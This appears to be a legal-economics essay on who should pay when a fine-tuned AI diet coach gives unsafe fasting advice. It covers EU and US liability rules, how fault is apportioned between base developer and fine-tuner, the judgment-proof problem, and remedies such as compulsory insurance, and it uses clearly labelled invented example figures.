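The AI LEAD Act, introduced by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley in September 2025, would create a national product liability law for AI. A deployer, meaning a company that uses an AI system or offers it to others, would be liable like a developer if it substantially modified or deliberately misused the system. As in the EU's Directive, a cheap change could be enough to make a company liable in this way. Congress doesn't appear to have passed the bill.

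### Three possible causes of the diet coach's advice

The advice about fasting could have come from a flaw in the base model, from the fine-tuning, or from an interaction between them. To help tell these apart, an expert could take the firm's base model and a comparable one, fine-tune one copy of each on the firm's warm conversations and another on neutral conversations, and ask all four models the same 1,000 questions about fasting. The table gives invented results for each possible cause.

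| Base model | Conversations | Unsafe answers: flaw in base | Unsafe answers: flaw from fine-tuning | Unsafe answers: interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparable model | Neutral | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Firm's base model | Neutral | 180 | 20 | 30 |
| Comparable model | Firm's | 30 | 190 | 50 |
| Firm's base model (the coach) | Firm's | 200 | 200 | 200 |

Cheap fine-tuning makes this kind of evidence affordable. The three extra training runs would cost about $450, although having a dietitian mark all 4,000 answers would cost about $27,000. The user's own expert could train the open-weight model. With a hosted model, the experiment would need the host's cooperation and would be impossible if the host had deleted the base model.

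Whichever of the three causes applies, the firm will argue that the injury would have happened anyway, because the user was already planning a long fast. The user has to show that the coach's encouragement or tips made a difference. In the EU, a court must presume a causal link once the user has proved that the coach is defective and that the injury is typical of such a defect, but the firm can try to rebut the presumption. If the user was also at fault, courts in both legal systems may reduce the compensation.

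If the flaw is in the base model, an injured user in the EU must prove the injury, the defect in the coach and the link between them. That is enough to claim against the firm, which can't avoid liability by blaming its supplier. To claim against the base developer as well, the user must prove that the model was a defective component and made the coach defective. The comparable model's better results would help show a defect, but a product isn't defective just because a better one exists. If the firm pays compensation, it can seek to recover the money from the developer, unless the open-source exemption applies.

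In the US, the user would argue that the base model itself was defective. The comparable model's results would be good evidence of a reasonable alternative design. The developer would reply that it supplied a general assistant, not a health product. The firm might also be negligent for launching a health coach without checking its answers.

If the flaw came from the fine-tuning, the EU claim against the firm is the same. In countries that allow the defence, the firm could try to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect. But the test is the most advanced knowledge available, not what the firm itself knew, and researchers published findings on warm models in 2025. The base developer has a good defence if it released open weights, because its model was safe when the firm downloaded it. It would be in a weaker position if it had hosted the training.

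An American user would have to prove that the firm failed to take reasonable care or chose an unreasonably dangerous design. A claim against the base developer would probably fail unless the developer had substantially participated in making the coach or should have warned about the effects of warmth training.

In the EU, the user's claim against the firm is no harder than before, because the user has to prove only that the finished coach was defective. The firm must disclose relevant evidence once the claim is plausible. If the case is still too technically difficult, the user needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court then presumes it. The European Parliament and Council say the user doesn't have to explain how an AI system works inside.

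The difficult dispute comes afterwards, between the firm and the developer. To recover compensation from the developer, the firm has to show that the base model was itself defective. The easier rules on proof are meant for people claiming compensation, so the firm may not benefit from them. It would have to argue that a model sold or promoted for fine-tuning is defective if ordinary training removes its cautious behaviour. The developer would answer that no known method preserves this behaviour through every kind of fine-tuning.

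In the US, the user must prove fault or a design defect without the EU's presumptions, although American courts give both sides wide access to each other's documents. The firm's best argument is that it couldn't have foreseen the interaction. But Blycha and colleagues explain that courts generally ask whether a party could foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. Anyone training a diet coach could foresee that it might encourage dangerous dieting.

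The user may also recover less than the full loss. Some states still have joint and several liability, but others make each defendant pay only its own share. If a jury in one of those states assigned 44% of the fault to a foreign developer that the user couldn't reach, the user might get only 56% of the damages.

### Dividing the blame for an interaction

Hilbert proposes dividing liability according to the decisions people made at each layer of an AI system, from its training objective to its use and later supervision. At each layer, a court would ask whether the party made the decision itself, whether the decision caused a foreseeable kind of harm, and how large the party's share of liability should be. Parties whose decisions shaped the harmful output more specifically would bear more of the blame. If nobody could separate the parties' contributions, they would be jointly liable.

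This works well for the first two causes, where one company is mostly to blame. Fine-tuners are harder to place in the layers, because Hilbert assigns training to the AI developer and deployment to the company offering the product, and the diet-coaching firm did some of both.

The third cause is a harder test. In the interaction column, the coach gave 180 more unsafe answers than the comparable model with neutral training. Of these, the firm's base model alone accounts for 10 and the firm's conversations alone for 30, while the other 140 appear only when the two are combined.

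Removing either one would have prevented most of the harm. Using the comparable base model would have avoided 150 unsafe answers, and using neutral conversations would have avoided 170. Those figures add up to 320, far more than the 180 there are to share out. If the injury cost €100,000, the developer's share would depend almost entirely on how a court assigned the 140:

| Who answers for the combination | Developer pays | Firm pays |
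|---|---|---|
| The firm, because it chose the combination | €6,000 | €94,000 |
| Both equally | €44,000 | €56,000 |
| The developer, because it promoted fine-tuning without a warning | €83,000 | €17,000 |

Even a perfect experiment wouldn't be enough to divide liability between the companies, because a court also has to decide what each should have known and done. Reed and colleagues, who write about regulation rather than damages, suggest looking at each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm. By those standards, the firm should usually bear more of the blame, because only the firm could test the finished coach before users saw it. The developer's share should rise if it knew that similar training weakened the model's caution and didn't disclose it.

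Hilbert also suggests borrowing from American law on polluted land, which makes each company that contributed liable for its share and requires it to prove that it should pay less. This rule would give developers and fine-tuners a reason to keep their test results and old model versions. But it would favour the party that can afford more experiments. A large developer could train dozens of comparison models and hire experts to mark them, while the firm might struggle to pay for four.

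A fairer version would make the developer disclose its own tests of how fine-tuning affects the model, and make the firm disclose its training conversations, its adapter and any checks it ran before launch. If either had nothing to show, the court could presume that proper testing would have revealed the danger. The EU's Directive already has a similar rule for the user's claim, under which a court must presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence. Extending it to disputes between companies would help a small fine-tuner that could not find out alone why its friendly conversations had a bad effect.

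## Paying for harm when the fine-tuner is too small to pay

An injured user can win in court and still get little money. If a company owes more than it has, its owners normally don't have to make up the difference. Economists call a company judgment-proof if its assets and insurance can't cover the damages it would owe. Cheap fine-tuning makes such companies more common in AI, because a company no longer needs much money to launch a product.

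Suppose the diet-coaching firm has $1 million in assets and a serious injury costs $500,000. The firm could probably survive one claim. But all its users talk to the same model, so one flaw could injure many of them before anyone noticed, and twenty such injuries would cost $10 million. Some users will also be unusually vulnerable. Hilbert cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of its users in a given week show signs of psychosis or mania. At the same rate, a diet app with 100,000 weekly users would have about 70 who show such signs.

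### A test that doesn't pay for itself

Suppose a $50,000 test would cut the chance of the $10 million harm from 2% to 1%. The test is worth running because it would reduce expected harm by $100,000. But the firm can lose at most its $1 million, so the test would reduce its own expected loss by only 1% of that, or $10,000, and the firm skips the test.

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the general reason. Someone with $30,000 in assets will treat a possible liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. In the example, the test pays for itself only if

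1% × the firm's assets ≥ $50,000

which means the firm needs at least $5 million.

A poor firm may still run a cheap, quick test while skipping a thorough one. The $13,000 review by a dietitian is worth running if it lowers the chance of the $10 million harm by at least 0.13 percentage points, but the firm itself gains only if the chance falls by at least 1.3 points. The short comparison on fifty fasting questions costs about $640, so the firm gains from it if the chance falls by at least 0.064 points.

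A firm with few assets may also launch a product that does more harm than good. Suppose the coach would make a profit of $60,000 before liability. The firm's expected liability is 2% of $1 million, or $20,000, so it expects to make $40,000 and launches the coach. But the expected harm is $200,000, so society would be better off without the coach unless users value it far more than they pay for it.

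These figures assume strict liability, under which even a careful firm has to pay. Under negligence, a firm that runs the test owes nothing if courts accept the test as reasonable care, so testing is worth the cost for firms with at least $2.5 million. Shavell therefore finds the problem less severe under negligence. The firm with $1 million would still skip the test, because it would spend $50,000 to avoid an expected payment of $20,000.

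Small firms also have little reason to buy insurance. Without the test, a fair premium for $10 million of cover would be $200,000, and nine-tenths of it would go toward harm the firm would never have had to pay for. In Shavell's model, a firm that cares only about its average profit buys no insurance, and a more cautious firm buys it only if its assets are above a certain level.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports strong evidence of the judgment-proof effect from studies of environmental liability. Polluters and fine-tuners cause very different kinds of harm, but in either business a firm that can't pay for harm has the same weak incentive to prevent it. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes the same problem in AI legal services, which often come from young companies with limited funds.

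### Making the base developer pay the rest

If the base developer had to pay the $9 million that the fine-tuner can't, the test would save the developer 1% of that, or $90,000, which is more than the test costs.

A developer that hosts the fine-tuning can act on this incentive. It can refuse to run the coach until the fine-tuner provides test results, or run the test itself and add the cost to the bill. If competition keeps the developer's fees close to its costs, the fine-tuner pays for the test, the developer's remaining $90,000 of expected liability and $10,000 of its own. The total is $150,000, the full cost of offering the tested coach. The fine-tuner will launch the coach only if it earns at least that much from it.

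Higher fees can weaken the fine-tuner's incentives a little. After paying an extra $90,000, it has only $910,000 left to lose, so the test saves it $9,100 instead of $10,000. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) cites this effect as one reason to make the second company liable for only part of the shortfall. Another reason is that a company facing such liability may keep its assets low. Neither effect matters much if the host is rich and insists on the test.

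The developer of an open-weight model can't impose requirements after release. Its expected bill for one untested coach is 2% of $9 million, or $180,000. It could charge for the weights, but people can easily copy the files. It could forbid health products in its licence, but that would stop only the firms that comply. If 1,000 firms download the model and ten of them build products as risky as the coach, the developer's expected bill is $1.8 million for a model it gives away. A developer that gains little from openness would probably stop releasing weights.

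Liability would also give the developer a reason to do some useful work before release, such as filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data. But the developer would have to pay for harm from many careless fine-tuning runs that it couldn't have prevented.

### Customers who differ in risk and wealth

*Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (Hay and Spier, 2005) works out when a manufacturer should pay for harm its customers cause, using guns as the main example. For AI, the manufacturer is the base developer, the customer is the fine-tuner, and the people at risk are the product's users.

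If customers can pay for all the harm they cause, Hay and Spier find that they alone should be liable. They will take enough care themselves, and will also pay extra for safer products, so manufacturers have a reason to supply them. If customers can't pay in full and are all alike, the best form of strict liability makes the customer pay what it can and the manufacturer pay the rest. Competition then sets the price at

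p = x + π(d − w)

where x is the cost of making the product, including its safety features, π is the probability of harm, d is the damage and w is the customer's assets. For the tested coach, the second part is 1% of $9 million, the same $90,000 as before. Customers still take too little care, because they have only w to lose. But the manufacturer makes the product as safe as it should be given their behaviour, and the higher price keeps people from buying too much of it.

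The result can reverse when some customers are more dangerous than others. In one of Hay and Spier's examples, a product costs $10 to make. Of every 100 customers, 99 cause no harm and value the product at $12.99. One causes $300 of harm and values it at $310.01. None of them can pay damages. If the manufacturer isn't liable, it charges $10 and everybody buys, which is the best outcome because each customer's benefit exceeds the full cost, including any harm. If the manufacturer is liable, it must add $3 to the price to cover the average harm. At $13, the harmless customers leave, so the price rises to $310 and only the dangerous customer still buys. The total net benefit falls from about $296 to one cent.

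Manufacturer liability does better than leaving the harm with customers if the dangerous customers are the ones who leave when the price rises, but it may do worse if the harmless ones leave instead. Either could happen with AI. A shop that wants friendlier emails would probably drop a customised model quickly if it became expensive, while someone who wants a model without safeguards might pay a lot for it. A host can reduce this problem by charging riskier customers more, such as health apps more than email tools. Hay and Spier assume that manufacturers can't tell their customers apart, which fits open weights better than hosting.

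Differences in wealth cause another distortion. A rich fine-tuner pays for its own accidents, so it doesn't want to pay a price that also covers the accidents of poor ones. If the developer can't tell which customers are rich, it can attract them with a version with excessive safety features but no liability charge. In Hay and Spier's model, the extra safety has to cost as much as the liability charge, because otherwise poor customers would choose that version too. For AI, the result might be a heavily restricted model for large companies that would have tested their products properly anyway. Making the manufacturer liable is still better if enough customers are poor.

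These results depend on perfect competition, manufacturers that can always pay, and customers who can tell how safe a product is. The market for closed models is far from perfectly competitive. Hay and Spier warn that without strong competition, liability would still change prices but might not make them efficient. Fine-tuners also can't easily tell how well a model's safety behavior will survive their training.

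Hay and Spier leave open how far up the supply chain liability should go. They ask whether the suppliers of the fertiliser, diesel fuel and rental truck used in the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing should all have paid. One could ask the same about the company that rented out the chips for the diet coach.

### The party best placed to prevent the harm

Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972), in *Hacia un test para determinar la responsabilidad objetiva*, the Spanish translation of an American law article, propose a test for where liability should stop. A court would ask only which party was in the best position to compare a precaution's cost with the harm it would prevent and to act on that comparison, rather than make the comparison itself as in a negligence case. That party would then pay for the accident even if it had been careful, and would have to decide which precautions were worth taking.

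They illustrate the danger of choosing the wrong party with a $100 accident that the injurer could prevent for $5 and the victim for $50. If the victim's own carelessness would defeat the claim, the injurer may do nothing and wait for the victim to act. The victim then prevents the accident, but at a cost $45 higher than the injurer's. The same could happen if a developer knows about a weakness and leaves every fine-tuner to discover it.

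Calabresi and Hirschoff also divide a precaution's cost among the accidents it prevents, so a $100 device that prevents ten equally bad accidents costs $10 for each. By the same reasoning, a $400 study of warmth training costs 40 cents per firm if 1,000 firms use the result, so the base developer is the best party to run it. The fine-tuner is usually the best party to test the finished coach, though a host may be better placed to ensure the test happens.

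Sometimes one party is best at judging a risk and another is best at acting on it. Calabresi and Hirschoff accept that a court then has to compare their advantages. Critics doubt that courts can do this reliably.

The approach also works only if the chosen party bears the cost. The diet-coaching firm may be the best party to prevent the harm, but with $1 million in assets it will still skip a $50,000 test unless it has a reason to act as though it had more to lose.

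### Whether upstream liability favours large firms

If base developers had to pay for harm that fine-tuners caused but couldn't pay for, the largest developers could cope best. A developer with billions of dollars could absorb a $9 million judgment, while a university or a start-up might go bankrupt. If the smaller developer couldn't pay either, users would be little better off. The rule might also burden domestic open-weight developers while having little effect on foreign ones, which are harder to sue.

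Fine-tuners would feel the effect through prices and access. If an open-weight developer charged $180,000 for the risk of an untested coach, the fine-tuner's total expected cost would be $200,000. A tested coach would cost only $150,000, but the developer can't check whether a coach has been tested, so it can't offer a discount. Products that would earn between $150,000 and $200,000 would disappear, even though they would be worth offering with the test.

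*Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* adds that liability often discourages useful new products. One reason is that courts tend to compare a firm's conduct with industry custom, which favours established methods over new ones.

But ordinary liability also treats large and small firms differently. A rival with $10 million in assets would run the test and face an expected cost of $150,000, while the firm with $1 million would skip it and face $20,000. The small firm gets a $130,000 advantage because it can't pay for the harm it might cause. Some of the small firms that upstream liability would drive out are in the market only because injured users bear costs the firms can't pay.

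The objection is therefore strong against making open-weight developers pay for everything, but weaker against making hosts pay. A host can reduce what it has to pay by checking its customers' tests, and the cost to a careful fine-tuner stays close to the true cost of its product. Hosts may still turn small customers away if checking them takes more effort than their business is worth.

### How contracts and insurance divide the risk

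Contracts mostly place the risk on the fine-tuner. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models under the Apache License 2.0, which provides the work "as is", without warranties, and makes the firm using it "solely responsible for determining the appropriateness of using or redistributing the Work". If that firm offers its own customers a warranty, it must also protect the original developer from any resulting liability.

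Closed developers have offered more, though mainly for disputes over intellectual property. OpenAI's business terms of November 2023 promised to cover customers against claims that its services infringed someone's intellectual property, but not if the claim arose from the customer's own fine-tuning. Customers, in turn, had to cover OpenAI for claims about their applications. Under those terms, a firm whose coach gave dangerous advice couldn't have used OpenAI's indemnity and might have had to reimburse OpenAI. But the firm could pay only what its assets and insurance covered, so a developer that had to pay the missing $9 million couldn't recover it from the firm.

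Many fine-tuners probably try to limit their liability too. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* notes that AI legal services often do so in their terms of use. Such clauses may not stop a claim for physical injury, but they could discourage people from making one.

Ordinary business insurance may not cover harm that a small fine-tuner cannot pay for. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI, drafted by the insurance data company Verisk, to general liability policies. In 2025, the start-up Armilla began offering specialist policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for claims that arise when an AI system performs worse than expected. Such a policy suits a firm whose model gets worse after launch, but it may not help one whose coach gave careless advice about fasting from the first day, unless the insurer's initial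 assessment covered that subject.

### Comparing the remedies

Users who understood the risk would avoid an unsafe diet coach or pay less for it, which would give the firm a reason to test. Shavell therefore finds that rules requiring firms to hold assets or insurance tend to do more harm than good when the only people at risk are well-informed customers. This is a good argument for exempting some business software from such rules, but it applies poorly to the diet coach, whose users can't tell from a friendly conversation that its medical answers have got worse.

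The table shows how the main remedies would affect the firm with $1 million, assuming that premiums equal expected claims and that hosts and developers pass on their costs.

| Remedy | Does the firm test? | Firm's expected cost | Money available for a $10 million harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | $20,000 | $1 million |
| Compulsory full insurance, if the insurer can check the test | Yes | $150,000 | $10 million |
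| Compulsory full insurance, if it can't | No | $200,000 | $10 million |
| Minimum assets of $5 million | Firm can't enter | None | At least $5 million from firms that can |
| Shared fund with a flat levy | No | $20,000 plus the levy | $10 million, if the fund is large enough |
| Developer pays the rest, hosted | Yes | $150,000 | $10 million |
| Developer pays the rest, open weights | No | Up to $200,000 | $10 million, if the developer can pay |

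Compulsory insurance works well if the insurer can check whether the firm has run the test. Running the test then cuts the premium for full cover from $200,000 to $100,000, which saves the firm more than the test costs. Insurance has to be compulsory because, as *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* points out, a judgment-proof firm has no interest in insuring against liabilities it will never pay.

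If the insurer can't check the firm's precautions, full insurance can make the firm less careful. With a fixed premium and nothing of its own at stake, the firm has no financial reason to run even the $640 comparison. Shavell's example is a power company whose insurer can verify safety equipment but not how well the staff are trained. Fine-tuning, too, can be checked only in part. An insurer can ask for the model, test it with its own questions and compare the answers with the original model's. But the firm can retrain the coach the next day for about $150, so the policy would have to require a new test after each change. Insurers may also worry that many customers use the same few base models and could have the same accident at the same time.

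A minimum-asset rule is simpler to enforce, and firms with at least $5 million would choose to run the test. But the rule keeps out small firms that could easily have paid for their expected harm. In an example from Shavell, scaled to thousands of dollars, an activity has a 10% chance of causing a $100,000 harm, however careful people are, so the expected harm is $10,000. The activity is worth $5,000 to two-thirds of people and $15,000 to the rest, so only the second group should take part. An asset requirement has to be $50,000 to keep the first group out, and it also excludes people in the second group who have less than that. Compulsory insurance costs $10,000, so only the second group buys it, and anyone in that group with $10,000 can take part. Shavell proves that the best insurance requirement always beats the best asset requirement when insurers can observe how careful people are,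 but either may be better when they can't.

A shared fund compensates people best but does the least for safety. Shavell mentions funds in New York and New Jersey that compensate people injured by drivers who can't pay. If 1,000 fine-tuners paid equally into such a fund and ten were as risky as the untested coach, each of the 1,000 would owe $1,800 a year, assuming the risks are yearly. That is twelve times the price of the diet coach's training run, and careful firms would pay as much as careless ones. A levy based on sales would burden small firms less but still wouldn't reward testing. However, a fund avoids many legal costs. In an American survey that Shavell cites in the 2005 paper, injured people received only 42% of what defendants paid out.

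A law that only required the test would make the product safer, but the firm's expected cost would then be only $60,000, so it might still launch a coach whose full cost is $150,000. Injured users would still have only $1 million to claim.

Compulsory insurance seems the best starting point for fine-tuned products that give health advice, because tests can show whether the product is reasonably safe and the requirement would be the same for open and hosted models. Shavell finds that the best level of required cover may be lower than the worst possible harm, since some firms that should be in the market can't afford full cover. In the example, the firm would have reason to run the test once its assets and cover together exceeded $5 million, at an expected cost of about $100,000.

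If a fine-tuner can't pay in full, its host could be liable for part of the shortfall, because hosts can demand test results before running a model. Open-weight developers should be liable for flaws in their own models and for weaknesses they knew about and didn't disclose, but not automatically for harm caused by every customer that can't pay. Some people injured by fine-tuned open models would still not be fully compensated, and a modest fund could pay them the rest. Developers of widely used models should pay part of its cost, since they benefit when thousands of small firms build on their work.
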